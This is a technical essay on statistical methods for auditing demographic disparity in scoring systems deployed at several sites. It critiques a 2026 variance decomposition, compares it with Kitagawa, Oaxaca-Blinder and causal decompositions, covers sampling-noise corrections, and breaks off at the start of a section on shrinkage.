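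| Share at A, group 0 / group 1 | Pooled gap | G2 | V_mix | V_bar | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.200 |
| 60% / 40% | 8 points | 0.020 | 0.096 | 0.084 | −0.160 |
| 70% / 30% | 16 points | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.076 | −0.120 |
| 80% / 20% | 24 points | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.076 | −0.080 |
| 90% / 10% | 32 points | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.084 | −0.040 |

V_mix is largest when there is no selection. As the groups separate, each group's applicants concentrate at one employer, so there is less mixing within each group and its mixture moves closer to its barycenter. The recipe leads to a diagnosis of selection when the shares are 70% and 30% and of heterogeneity when they are 80% and 20%, although selection is the only cause in both rows and is stronger in the second.

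The switch happens at a difference of exactly 50 points between the shares. At any rank,

(*B* − *C*)² − (*M* − *B*)² = (*M* − *C*)(2*B* − *M* − *C*)

which is zero wherever *M* equals *C*. In this example, the mixtures differ from the centre only over a stretch of ranks whose width is the pooled gap *g*. In that stretch, *C* is 0.5, *M* is 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1, and the barycenters equal the shares *s*₀ and *s*₁ at A. The right-hand side is then *s*₀ − 0.75 for group 0 and 0.25 − *s*₁ for group 1. Averaging these over two equally large groups and multiplying by the width gives

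V_bar − V_mix = ½*g*(*s*₀ − *s*₁ − ½)

With shares of 80% and 20%, this is ½ × 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.012, which matches 0.076 − 0.064.

The same formula applies to the paper's own example, where one deployment accepts everybody and the other accepts nobody. Moving the group means to a quarter of a standard deviation from zero makes the acceptance rates about 40% and 60%. V_mix is then 0.24 and V_bar is 0.21, so making the groups more alike changes the diagnosis from heterogeneity to selection.

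### Opposite causes can give identical terms

Neither a better threshold nor a rule that also used R would fix the diagnosis. In the running example, we can swap the two employers for group 1 only, so that its 20 applicants with a 60% selection rate are at B and its 80 applicants with a 20% rate are at A.

| | Group 0: selected | Group 1: selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 48 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
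| Employer B | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Both together | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Each group now sends 80% of its applicants to A and 20% to B, so there is no selection into deployments. All the disparity comes from unequal rates within deployments, which favour group 0 by 40 points at A and group 1 by 40 points at B. Yet G2, V_mix, V_bar and R are still 0.060, 0.064, 0.076 and −0.080.

The four terms must be the same for the running example and its rearranged version. The server calculates a group's mixture and barycenter from the group's share and score distribution at each deployment, and it doesn't matter which deployment is which. It then compares these averages between the two groups. It never compares the groups within the same deployment, where the two cases differ. Any rule that uses only these four numbers must therefore give both cases the same diagnosis, and so must be wrong about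 at least one of them.

Classical two-way analysis of variance has trouble dividing the variation that group and deployment share, but it does use the four separate cells. It would show no interaction in the running example and a large one in the rearranged version.

Reversing the order of the deployments for one group is also how Charpentier and colleagues created negative selection from positive selection. If each group is spread equally over the deployments, this only renames the deployments for that group, so V_mix, V_bar and R cannot change. In the eight-person example given earlier for this experiment, V_mix and V_bar are both 6.75 and R is −9 under either allocation, although only one allocation has gaps inside the deployments. The description of the experiment implies that the COMPAS deployments were of similar size. If so, the terms would have reflected little or nothing of the much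 larger local disparities under negative selection.

### The conflict with the paper's corollary

Charpentier and colleagues' corollary contradicts their recipe. According to the corollary, V_bar is the whole disparity when a group's scores do not depend on the deployment, a condition they describe as "no cross-silo heterogeneity within each sensitive group". Yet in the recipe they interpret a dominant V_bar as a sign of that heterogeneity.

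Two examples of this are the case where both employers select 52% of group 0 and 28% of group 1, and random allocation in the COMPAS experiment. Five random samples of the same people differ only by chance, so V_mix would be close to zero and V_bar close to 0.76. An auditor who followed the recipe would look for differences between the deployments, even though they were random samples of one population.

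The paper also describes V_bar as a "structural" component of the demographic disparity, so a more charitable reading is perhaps that a dominant V_bar means the system scores the groups differently regardless of deployment. This reading gives the right answer for the 52% and 28% case and for random allocation. It still gives the wrong answer for the running example, the paper's own example and the bell curves, since in all three the system treats the groups alike inside every deployment.

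The corollary's other part, on parity within deployments, holds under either reading, but it implies only that G2 disappears when the groups are spread in the same proportions. When the groups are split evenly between A and B, V_mix and V_bar are both 0.1. More generally, whenever there is no pooled disparity, every mixture equals the overall centre. V_mix and V_bar are then equal and can be any size, and R cancels them.

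### What V_mix and V_bar do measure

V_mix measures level heterogeneity, meaning any difference between deployments in the scores of people from the same group. It is zero exactly when each group has the same score distribution at every deployment that its members use. In forecasting, the same difference separates pooling forecasts from averaging their quantiles. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, attributes the extra spread of the pooled forecast to the forecasters' disagreement about the mean. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that pooling preserves the variation between models, while averaging quantiles cancels it on the assumption that it is sampling error. In an audit, deployments take the place of forecasters, and V_mix reflects how much their scores differ within each group.

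The recipe's label for V_mix is therefore nearly backwards, because it attributes to selection a term that responds to heterogeneity within groups. Swapping the two labels wouldn't fix this, because V_bar measures how far the groups' average quantile functions are from a centre made of mixtures, not selection. V_bar also contains the whole gap in means and some of the same level heterogeneity.

A dominant V_mix can coincide with pure selection. Suppose three employers give everyone who applies a score of 20, 50 and 80 respectively. Group 0 sends them 10%, 80% and 10% of its applicants, and group 1, which is equally large, sends 40%, 20% and 40%. Both groups average 50, but group 1's scores are more spread out, and allocation is the only reason. Both barycenters are 50 at every rank, so

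V_mix = ½ × (0.2 × 30² + 0.8 × 30²) = 450

The overall centre is 20 and 80 for the outer tenths, 35 and 65 for the next three tenths on each side, and 50 in the middle, which gives

V_bar = 0.2 × 30² + 0.6 × 15² = 315

G2 is 0.25 × 0.6 × 30² = 135, and R is −630. The recipe gives the right answer here because the groups have equal means, so differences between group means add nothing to V_bar.

Even so, V_mix does not measure the allocation. Suppose 25%, 50% and 25% of each group applied to the three employers. There would be no selection and no disparity, but V_mix would still be 0.5 × 30² = 450. The change would appear in V_bar, which would rise to 450. In the case where 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 apply to A, exchanging the employers for group 1 again removes the selection but leaves the terms unchanged. V_mix is the larger term in both versions.

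V_mix can also be zero when there is a disparity, but it can never account for all of the disparity, because V_bar is then always positive. The average of the top tenth of a group's pooled scores is at least as high as the average of the top tenths taken from each deployment separately, because pooling lets a high-scoring deployment contribute more people. The second average is also the average over the top tenth of the group's barycenter. If V_bar were zero, every group's barycenter would equal the overall centre, which is the average of the groups' mixtures. Every group's top tenth would then score at least as high as the average of all the groups' top tenths, which is possible only if they all score the same. The same argument works for any share, so the pooled distributions would have to be identical. V_bar is therefore positive even when selection causes the entire pooled gap.

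The Fréchet variance of a group's distributions across deployments measures level heterogeneity better than V_mix does, and an auditor can compute it from the same reports. For the bell curves, where the deployments' means are one standard deviation apart, the Fréchet variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16 for each group, compared with 0.006 for V_mix. For the yes-or-no decisions at A and B, the two are equal. V_mix never exceeds the Fréchet variance, and for small shifts between deployments it shrinks with the fourth power of the shift, while the Fréchet variance shrinks with the square.

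### What survives, and what nobody has reported

These results show that the paper is wrong to assign causes to V_mix and V_bar, but they leave most of it intact. The identity is correct, as the totals in every table above confirm, and so are the bounds on R. G2 measures the pooled disparity, and nothing in the five cases counts against estimating it from quantile reports. The paper is also right to warn that local audits can mislead.

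Charpentier and colleagues posted the paper's only version on 21 February 2026. It says that the decomposition helps to disentangle selection from heterogeneity in the COMPAS experiment and refers readers to an appendix for the full tables. Those tables give the gap in average scores, the disparity, W2, and H2, which the paper describes as "pooled heterogeneity". H2 cannot replace the missing terms because it is based on the squared difference between the groups' pooled cumulative distribution functions. It therefore takes no account of deployments and has the same pooled value, 0.0077, under all three allocations.

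There appears to be no published reply to the diagnostic. Akbari, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sliced Wasserstein Sketches with Error Certificates*, cite the paper for its quantile grids but do not discuss the decomposition. Their work is still relevant to the estimate of G2, because they point out that a fixed grid gives every range of ranks the same resolution, so most of the error can come from the tails or from gaps between possible scores. They instead choose the points and their weights to fit each distribution.

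Yes-or-no decisions are an extreme case of such a gap. With four quantiles, employer A would report 0, 0, 1 and 1, which suggests a selection rate of 50% when the true rate is 60%. Employer B would report 0, 0, 0 and 1, which suggests 25% when the true rate is 20%. For decisions, a deployment should instead report how many people it selected from each group.

The protocol already collects the data needed for the diagnosis. Each deployment reports its figures for both groups, so the server can compare group 0 with group 1 at A and at B before combining the figures. It would find no gap at either employer in the running example, and a 40-point gap at each, in opposite directions, in the rearranged version.

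## Which other decompositions separate composition from within-deployment gaps?

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two populations' death rates into a part that comes from their different age distributions and a part that comes from different death rates at the same age. If we replace ages with deployments and death rates with selection rates, her method divides a pooled gap into a composition part and a within-deployment part. It gives different results for the running example and its rearranged version, while the 2026 decomposition gives the same results for both.

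### Kitagawa's decomposition

The method needs two numbers for each group at each deployment: the share of the group that applied there, and the rate at which the deployment selected them. Then

within part = sum over deployments of (average share) × (group 0's rate − group 1's rate)

composition part = sum over deployments of (group 0's share − group 1's share) × (average rate)

where each average is the simple average of the two groups' figures. The parts always add up to the pooled gap. For the running example they are

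within: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0

composition: (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.24

In the rearranged version, both groups send 80% of their applicants to A, and the employers have 40-point gaps in opposite directions:

within: 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.24

composition: 0 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.4 = 0

Both parts have a sign, so an auditor can see which group each one favours. They also measure the gap itself, unlike the terms of an analysis of variance. The Census Bureau's 1993 manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* illustrates this difference with an example in which race may help predict whether a person is poor, while changes in racial composition explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. The manual extends the method to any number of factors, so an auditor could include the type of job as well as the employer.

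The within part is an average, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Both parts are zero in the earlier example where the groups split evenly and the employers have opposite 40-point gaps. An auditor therefore needs to publish the gap at each deployment along with the totals.

Wang and colleagues divide the pooled gap into one contribution per deployment. For each deployment, they take the share of all group 0 members it selects and subtract the share of all group 1 members it selects. Employer A selects 48 of the 100 people in group 0 and 12 of the 100 in group 1, so it contributes 36 points. Employer B contributes 4 − 16 = −12 points, and the total is 24. These contributions are useful for training a model to reduce the pooled gap, but they mix composition with treatment, since A contributes 36 points even though it selects both groups at the same rate.

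### The regression form

The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method in 1973, to study differences in wages. They fitted a separate linear regression for each group. Suppose the only characteristic is years of schooling, with group means *x*₀ and *x*₁, slopes *b*₀ and *b*₁, and intercepts *c*₀ and *c*₁. Then

gap in average wages = (*x*₀ − *x*₁)*b*₁ + [(*c*₀ − *c*₁) + *x*₀(*b*₀ − *b*₁)]

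Economists call the first term the explained part, because it comes from the difference in schooling. The term in square brackets is the unexplained part, which Oaxaca interpreted as an estimate of discrimination.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the Oaxaca-Blinder and Kitagawa methods are identical if the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical, and the analyst fits the regressions by ordinary least squares. An audit with deployment as its only characteristic meets these conditions, since each regression coefficient is then the selection rate at one deployment. Oaxaca and Sierminska also note that Kitagawa's method needs only rates and proportions, so institutions can use it without disclosing individual records.

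The regression form can include continuous characteristics, such as years of experience. But the explained part of a gap is not necessarily justified, and the unexplained part does not measure unequal treatment alone. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the unexplained part includes the contribution of anything the researchers did not observe.

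### Choosing the weights

A weakness of Kitagawa's method is that its division of the gap depends on the weights. The running example does not show this because each employer there selects both groups at the same rate. Suppose instead that A selects 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, while B selects 20% of each. As before, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 apply to A. Group 0's pooled rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60%, and group 1's is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26%, so the gap to be divided is 34 points.

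| Shares used for the within part | Within | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0's | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.6 × (50 − 20) = 18 |
| Group 1's | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.6 × (70 − 20) = 30 |
| Average | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.6 × (60 − 20) = 24 |

The first two rows differ by 12 points, which is the 60-point difference in shares multiplied by the 20-point gap at A. These points exist only because group 0 is concentrated at the employer that favours it. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version that lists this interaction separately, giving 4 points for within, 18 for composition and 12 for interaction.

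Each row corresponds to a different remedy. If A raised its rate for group 1 to 70%, the pooled gap would fall by 4 points, since few members of group 1 apply there. If A instead lowered its rate for group 0 to 50%, the gap would fall by 16 points. An auditor who wants to know how many members of group 1 lost a place through unequal rates should therefore use group 1's shares, which give 4 in every 100.

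When analysts have no particular remedy in mind, many average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among contributors in this way. Giving group 1 the same allocation as group 0 raises its rate from 26% to 44%, and then giving it the same selection rates raises it to 60%, so composition contributes 18 points and treatment 16. In the other order, treatment contributes 4 points and composition 30. The averages are 24 points for composition and 10 for treatment, the same as with Kitagawa's averaged weights.

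Averaging treats both orders as equally relevant, and it can hide that they give within parts with opposite signs. Suppose A selects 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, while B selects 20% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. With the same allocation as before (80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 at A), the pooled rates are 52% and 40%. The within part is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = +12 points with group 0's shares and 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 20 = −12 points with group 1's. The Shapley average is zero, although each employer has a 20-point gap.

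Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for reversals of this kind in data on deaths among intensive-care patients. They compared men and women in 139 overlapping or separate subsets, and counted those in which the explained or unexplained part changed sign when they switched the reference group.

| Model | Subsets with a reversal | Significant at the 5% level |
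|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

Better models evidently do not solve the problem, but the evidence for each reversal is weaker than the last column may suggest. In the subset the paper examines in detail, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. Measured characteristics explained +2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference and −0.7 with men as the reference, but only the +2.1 was clearly different from zero.

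Some economists use a pooled reference instead. In the 34-point example, A selects 66 of its 100 applicants and B selects 20 of its 100, so the composition part is 0.6 × (66 − 20) = 27.6 points and the within part is 6.4. This choice is also arbitrary, and A's pooled rate mostly reflects its selection rate for group 0. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both directions. The same counts give both results, so this requires no extra data, and an auditor needs to see both because their average is informative only if they agree in sign.

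### The same split at every cut-off

A selection rate is the share of people who score above a cut-off, so an auditor can repeat the decomposition at any cut-off. The split is exact each time because a group's pooled share above a cut-off is the weighted average of its shares at the deployments. Quantile functions do not combine this way, so the mixture and the barycenter differ.

Suppose that at A, half of group 0 scores 40 and half scores 60, while half of group 1 scores 10 and half scores 90. At B, half of each group scores 10 and half scores 30. 80% of group 0's applicants and 20% of group 1's apply to A, and the table uses averaged weights.

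| Cut-off | Group 0 above it | Group 1 above it | Gap | Within | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 50% | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 70 | 0% | 10% | −10 | −25 | 15 |

Composition favours group 0 at all three cut-offs, but the within-deployment part changes direction. A decomposition of average scores would not show this change, because both groups average 50 at A and 20 at B. The pooled averages are 44 and 26, and the whole 18-point gap would count as composition.

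In the earlier example with bell curves, both groups have the same distribution at each employer, so the within part is zero at every cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, 69% of A's applicants and 31% of B's applicants pass, and composition accounts for the full gap of 0.6 × 38 = 23 points. The 2026 recipe attributes this case to heterogeneity.

Economists reach the same split through counterfactual distributions. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, consider the wages that women would have if employers paid them as they pay men with the same characteristics. In an audit, the equivalent is the distribution of scores that group 1 would have if each deployment scored its members as it scores group 0:

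counterfactual share at or below *y* = sum over deployments of (group 1's share there) × (share of group 0 there scoring at or below *y*)

The within part is the difference between this distribution and group 1's actual one, with deployments weighted by group 1's shares. The composition part is the difference between this distribution and group 0's actual one. To express the results as differences in scores at a given rank, the analyst reads quantiles from the combined distributions instead of averaging the deployments' quantiles.

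For characteristics such as experience, the shares have to be estimated with a model. Chernozhukov and colleagues propose distribution regression, which fits a separate yes-or-no regression at each cut-off. It can handle scores that cluster at a few values, which quantile regression may fit poorly. This matters for wages, which bunch at the legal minimum, and would matter for a risk score with ten possible values. In their data, the falling real value of the US minimum wage explained much of the rise in wage inequality in the 1980s, while the decline of unions explained little.

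The formula requires members of group 0 at every deployment where group 1 is present. If 10% of group 1 attends a hospital with no patients from group 0, group 0's rate at that hospital is unknown and could be anything from 0% to 100%, which leaves the within-deployment part uncertain by 10 percentage points. Analysts often exclude such deployments, but the result then describes fewer people.

An auditor can approximate the split from the counts and quantiles in the protocol of Charpentier and colleagues. Suppose a deployment reports *k* quantiles for a group, and *m* of them are at or below the cut-off. The highest of these is at level (*m* − ½)/*k* and the next quantile is at (*m* + ½)/*k*, so the share of people at or below the cut-off is within 1/(2*k*) of *m*/*k*. With 50 quantiles, each share is accurate to within 1 percentage point and the within-deployment part to within 2 percentage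 points, apart from sampling error. If deployments report counts at a known cut-off, the auditor can compute the split exactly.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

The approach of Hamman and Dutta measures disparity as information. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

in bits. It is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Global disparity is the mutual information between group and decision in the pooled data. Local disparity is the same quantity inside each deployment, averaged over deployments in proportion to their size.

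In their example of local fairness with global unfairness, one bank's customers are 90% women and the other's are 90% men. The model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. Inside each bank the decision carries no information about sex, so local disparity is 0. In the pooled data, 90% of approved people are men. If the banks are equally large, approval rates are 10% for women and 90% for men. Knowing the decision then reduces uncertainty about sex from 1 bit to H(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so global disparity is 0.53 bits.

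Hamman and Dutta divide the two measures into three parts, none of which can be negative:

global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Unique disparity is information about the group that the decision carries and the deployment does not. Redundant disparity is information that both carry, as in the example of the two banks. Masked disparity is information available only from the decision and the deployment together. In the loan example where the two banks use opposite rules, neither the decision nor the bank alone reveals a person's sex, but the two together do.

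The decomposition therefore detects gaps in opposite directions that cancel out, which Kitagawa's totals miss. Its other two parts are harder to interpret, as four cases show. The first two columns of results are in percentage points and the last three are in bits.

| Case | Within | Composition | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0.044 | 0 |
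| Rearranged version | 24 | 0 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Both employers select 52% and 28%; 80% and 20% apply to A | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Opposite 40-point gaps, groups split evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Global disparity in the first three cases is H(0.40) − ½H(0.52) − ½H(0.28) = 0.971 − 0.927 = 0.044. In the third case, the whole gap arises inside the employers, yet unique disparity is zero and all of the global disparity counts as redundant, as in the running example.

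This follows from how unique disparity is defined. It is the smallest local disparity compatible with both how decisions relate to group in the pooled data and how the groups are spread across deployments. The actual rates inside the deployments do not enter the calculation. In the third case, pooled rates of 52% and 28% with an 80% and 20% allocation could have come from employers that select 60% and 20% of everyone, regardless of group, with no local disparity. Redundant disparity is therefore the part of the pooled disparity that allocation could account for, whether or not it does.

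This affects how to read one of Hamman and Dutta's experiments. They trained a model on US census data divided between two clients and varied how unevenly men and women were spread between them. Unique disparity was highest when the spread was even and fell as it became more uneven, while redundant and masked disparity rose. The definition would produce a pattern like this even if the model's decisions had stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the source of the disparity changed.

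Their theorems do not depend on this reading. For example, if the groups are spread evenly across deployments, redundant disparity is zero, and removing every local disparity also removes the global one. An auditor can calculate all the parts from counts of people by group, decision and deployment, although finding unique disparity takes a numerical search that needs more computation as the number of deployments grows.

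### What a causal claim needs

An auditor who attributes 24 points to composition cannot conclude from Kitagawa's arithmetic that the gap would disappear if both groups applied to the same employers in the same proportions, because that is a causal claim.

In one example from Charpentier and colleagues, a single trait determines both a person's deployment and the decision. The within part is zero, and composition accounts for the whole gap of 68 points. But moving people to the other deployment would not change the decision for anyone, because it depends only on the trait. The deployments have different acceptance rates because they receive different people.

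Selection on an unrecorded trait can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose both employers in the running example use one rule, which selects 70% of experienced applicants and 10% of inexperienced ones. In each group, five-sixths of A's applicants and one-sixth of B's are experienced. The selection rates are then 60% at A and 20% at B, as before. Overall, 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are experienced, so spreading both groups evenly over the employers would leave the pooled rates at 52% and 28%. An auditor who had recorded experience would attribute the whole gap to experience rather than to the employers.

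Conditioning on deployment can also create gaps that the system did not cause, when a person's deployment depends on both their group and something else that affects the decision. Suppose each group has 50 strong and 50 weak applicants, and both employers select 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, regardless of group. A recruiter sends group 0 applicants to employer A unless they are among the weakest, and group 1 applicants only if they are among the strongest.

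| | Employer A | Employer B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0: applied | 50 strong, 30 weak | 20 weak | 100 |
| Group 0: selected | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 50 |
| Group 1: applied | 20 strong | 30 strong, 50 weak | 100 |
| Group 1: selected | 16 of 20 (80%) | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 50 |

Both employers appear to favour group 1 by 22.5 points. Kitagawa's method gives a within part of −22.5 and a composition part of +22.5, whichever group's weights the auditor uses. Neither number measures an effect of the employers, because they are equally selective and treat equally strong applicants alike. Getting the same result with either group's weights is therefore not evidence that the two parts are causal effects.

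Chernozhukov and colleagues state that the effect of treating one population as another has a causal interpretation if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, membership of a population is unrelated to how they would fare under either treatment. That condition fails in this example because members of group 1 are stronger than members of group 0 at the same employer, so recording only the deployment is not enough. Recording each applicant's strength would solve the problem here. In a real audit, nobody can be sure that the records contain everything relevant, and IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* lists such untestable assumptions among the drawbacks of decomposition methods.

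Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, make the causal question explicit. They consider a treatment that people may or may not receive, and compare how each person would fare with and without it. In an audit, the treatment could be applying to A instead of B. If group 0 is the advantaged group, their four components are

- baseline: the gap that would remain if everyone applied to B
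- prevalence: the difference between the groups' shares at A, multiplied by the average effect of A on group 1
- effect: group 0's share at A, multiplied by the difference between A's average effects on the two groups
- selection: the difference between the groups in how strongly people who would gain more from A tend to go there, measured as a covariance

In the running example, the same counts by group and employer are consistent with two different answers. If A would raise anyone's chance by 40 points, the prevalence component is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points and the others are zero. If experience explains the employers' different rates, the baseline component is 24 points and the others are zero.

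The selection component is the main new part. Suppose half of each group has a 100% chance of being accepted at A and a 20% chance at B, while the other half has a 20% chance at both. Half of each group applies to A. In group 0 these are the people who gain from it, but in group 1 they are a random half. Group 0's pooled acceptance rate is ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60%, and group 1's is ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40%. The same share of each group applies to A, and the average effect of A is the same in both groups, so the selection component accounts for the whole 20-point gap. Kitagawa's method would count the gap as a within-deployment difference, because A accepts 100% of its applicants from group 0 and 60% from group 1. Better advice to group 1 about where to apply might close this gap without any change at A.

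Yu and Elwert's approach decomposes the observed gap and does not require anyone to define the effect of changing a person's race or sex, which is an advantage over causal mediation analysis. It still rests on three assumptions:

- A person's outcome depends on where that person goes, and not on where others go.
- Among people in the same group with the same recorded traits, where they go is unrelated to how they would fare at A or B.
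- Every such kind of person has some chance of going to either.

The first assumption fails when employers have a fixed number of vacancies. In the running example, A has 60 places and B has 20. If group 1 applied in the same proportions as group 0, A would have 160 applicants and B would have 40, so their rates would become 37.5% and 50%. Both groups would have a pooled rate of 40%, instead of the 52% the decomposition implies. The third assumption fails in the example from Charpentier and colleagues, where nobody with a trait above zero goes to the first deployment, so no data from such a system could show how these people would have fared there.

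This decomposition still depends on arbitrary choices. In the 34-point example, if nobody's choice of employer depends on unrecorded traits, the prevalence component is 18 and the effect component is 16, the same as Kitagawa's parts with group 0's shares. Yu and Elwert note that giving group 0 the same treatment rate as group 1 would change the scaling, and here the components would become 30 and 4. Making A the baseline instead of B changes the baseline component from 0 to 20 and the effect component from 16 to −4. Yu and Elwert's formulas are for a treatment with two values, so an audit of twenty hospitals would have to compare the hospitals in pairs or sort them into two types.

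Such an analysis needs more than the reports in the 2026 protocol. An employer cannot estimate from its own records how likely a given kind of person was to apply there, because those records include only people who applied. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) review methods for estimating causal effects without sharing raw data in *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference*. They warn that naive pooling can fail when sites differ in how people come to receive a treatment.

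| Method | What it identifies | Data needed | Arbitrary choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa | Within and composition parts of a gap in rates, as a description | Applicants and selections, by group and deployment | Whose weights to use |
| Oaxaca–Blinder | The same for averages, with other characteristics included | Individual records, or their averages and covariances | Reference group, characteristics and form of the regression |
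| Shapley averaging | The average of the parts over all orders of change | The same as for the method it averages | Giving every order equal weight |
| Split at every cut-off | Within and composition parts across the score distribution | Counts and quantiles, by group and deployment | Whose weights to use, and which cut-offs to report |
| Hamman and Dutta | Global and local disparity, and how much of the global part allocation could account for | Counts by group, decision and deployment | Definition of unique information |
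| Yu and Elwert | Causal contribution of going to one deployment instead of another, if the assumptions hold | Individual records with every trait that affects both where people go and how they fare | Order of the changes, and which deployment is the baseline |

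## How can real differences between deployments be told from sampling noise?

Kitagawa's method takes each deployment's selection rates as given, but they are estimates from a limited number of people. The measured gap between groups will therefore vary between deployments even if the tool treats the groups exactly the same way everywhere.

Suppose each deployment has 200 people from each group and selects about 40% of them. The standard error of its gap is

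√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

If the true gap were 5 points at every deployment, about 15% of deployments would have a measured gap above 10 points, and another 15% would appear to favour the other group. Ranking the deployments by measured gap would therefore reflect only sampling noise.

The noise has a known size, however, so an auditor can subtract the squared standard error from the observed variance, as in the estimation of variance components. If the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 6 points, then

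true variance = 6² − 4.9² = 36 − 24 = 12

and the true standard deviation is √12, or about 3.5 points. Two-thirds of the observed variance is noise.

### Squared gaps come out too large

Squaring an unbiased estimate of a gap overstates the squared gap, on average, by the estimate's sampling variance. Suppose that variance is 24. If the true gap is 5 points, the average squared estimate is 25 + 24 = 49, the same as for a true gap of 7 points measured without error. If the true gap is zero, the average squared estimate is still 24.

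The squared Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores has the same bias. Suppose both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an auditor samples *n* people from each. The *i*-th lowest score in a sample has a variance of 10,000 × *i*(*n* + 1 − *i*) / [(*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)], which averages 10,000 / [6(*n* + 1)] over the ranks. The difference between two independent samples has twice that variance, so

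average W2² = 10,000 / [3(*n* + 1)]

With 200 people per group this is 16.6, equivalent to a distance of 4.1 points. With 10 people per group it is 303, or 17.4 points, even though the groups do not differ. Sorting deployments by estimated distance therefore tends to put the smallest ones at the top. The Fréchet variance across deployments is also biased upward, and will be above zero even if the deployments are random samples of one population, as in the random allocation of the COMPAS data.

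An auditor can remove the bias that sampling noise adds to a squared gap in rates by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared estimate. Another method is to split each deployment's data into random halves and multiply the gap in one half by the gap in the other. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the product equals the true squared gap on average. Both methods sometimes give negative numbers, and replacing these with zeros before averaging over deployments brings the bias back.

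### Q, I-squared and the variance between deployments

Most of the standard tools come from medical research on combining trials. Let *g* be the estimated gap at a deployment, *s* its standard error and *k* the number of deployments. Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran, is

Q = sum over deployments of (*g* − *ḡ*)² / *s*²

where *ḡ* is the average gap, with each deployment weighted by 1/*s*². If the true gap is the same everywhere, Q follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, so it should be near *k* − 1. I-squared turns the excess into a share:

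I² = [Q − (*k* − 1)] / Q

It estimates how much of the observed variation is real, and analysts set it to zero if it is negative. The between-deployment variance, usually written τ², puts the excess back into squared points:

τ² = [Q − (*k* − 1)] / [*W* − (sum of 1/*s*⁴) / *W*], where *W* is the sum of 1/*s*²

When all the standard errors are equal, this reduces to the subtraction above, which gave 12.

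A confidence interval for τ² contains every value compatible with the observed spread. If the standard errors are equal and the true gaps follow a bell curve, (*k* − 1) × 36 / (24 + τ²) has a chi-square distribution. With ten deployments this is 324 / (24 + τ²), which should lie between 2.70 and 19.02 in 95% of cases. Solving for τ² gives a range from below zero to 96. Since τ² cannot be negative, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0 to 9.8 points. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of deployments, with the observed standard deviation held at 6 points.

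| Deployments | Q | Threshold for Q (5% level) | I² | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 33% | 0 to 16.5 points |
| 10 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 33% | 0 to 9.8 points |
| 50 | 73.5 | 66.3 | 33% | 1.1 to 5.6 points |
| 100 | 148.5 | 123.2 | 33% | 1.9 to 5.0 points |

With few deployments, a non-significant Q is only weak evidence that the deployments are alike. If the true standard deviation between deployments is 3.5 points, Q exceeds its threshold in only 18% of audits with five deployments and in about two-thirds of audits with fifty. I² looks equally precise in every row, but with five deployments its interval runs from 0 to 92%.

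I² also depends on sample size, so it should not be read as a measure of how much the true gaps differ. With 2,000 people per group instead of 200, the squared standard error falls from 24 to 2.4 and I² rises to 12 / 14.4, or 83%, although the true gaps vary as much as before. An auditor who wants to know whether the differences matter should look at τ, which is in percentage points.

Very small deployments cause a further problem, because their standard errors are themselves estimates. An employer that rejected all five applicants from each group has an estimated standard error of zero, which would give it infinite weight in Q.

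### Shrinkage

The variance between deployments also helps to estimate the gap at any one of them. A shrinkage estimate moves each observed gap towards the average, and moves noisy ones further:

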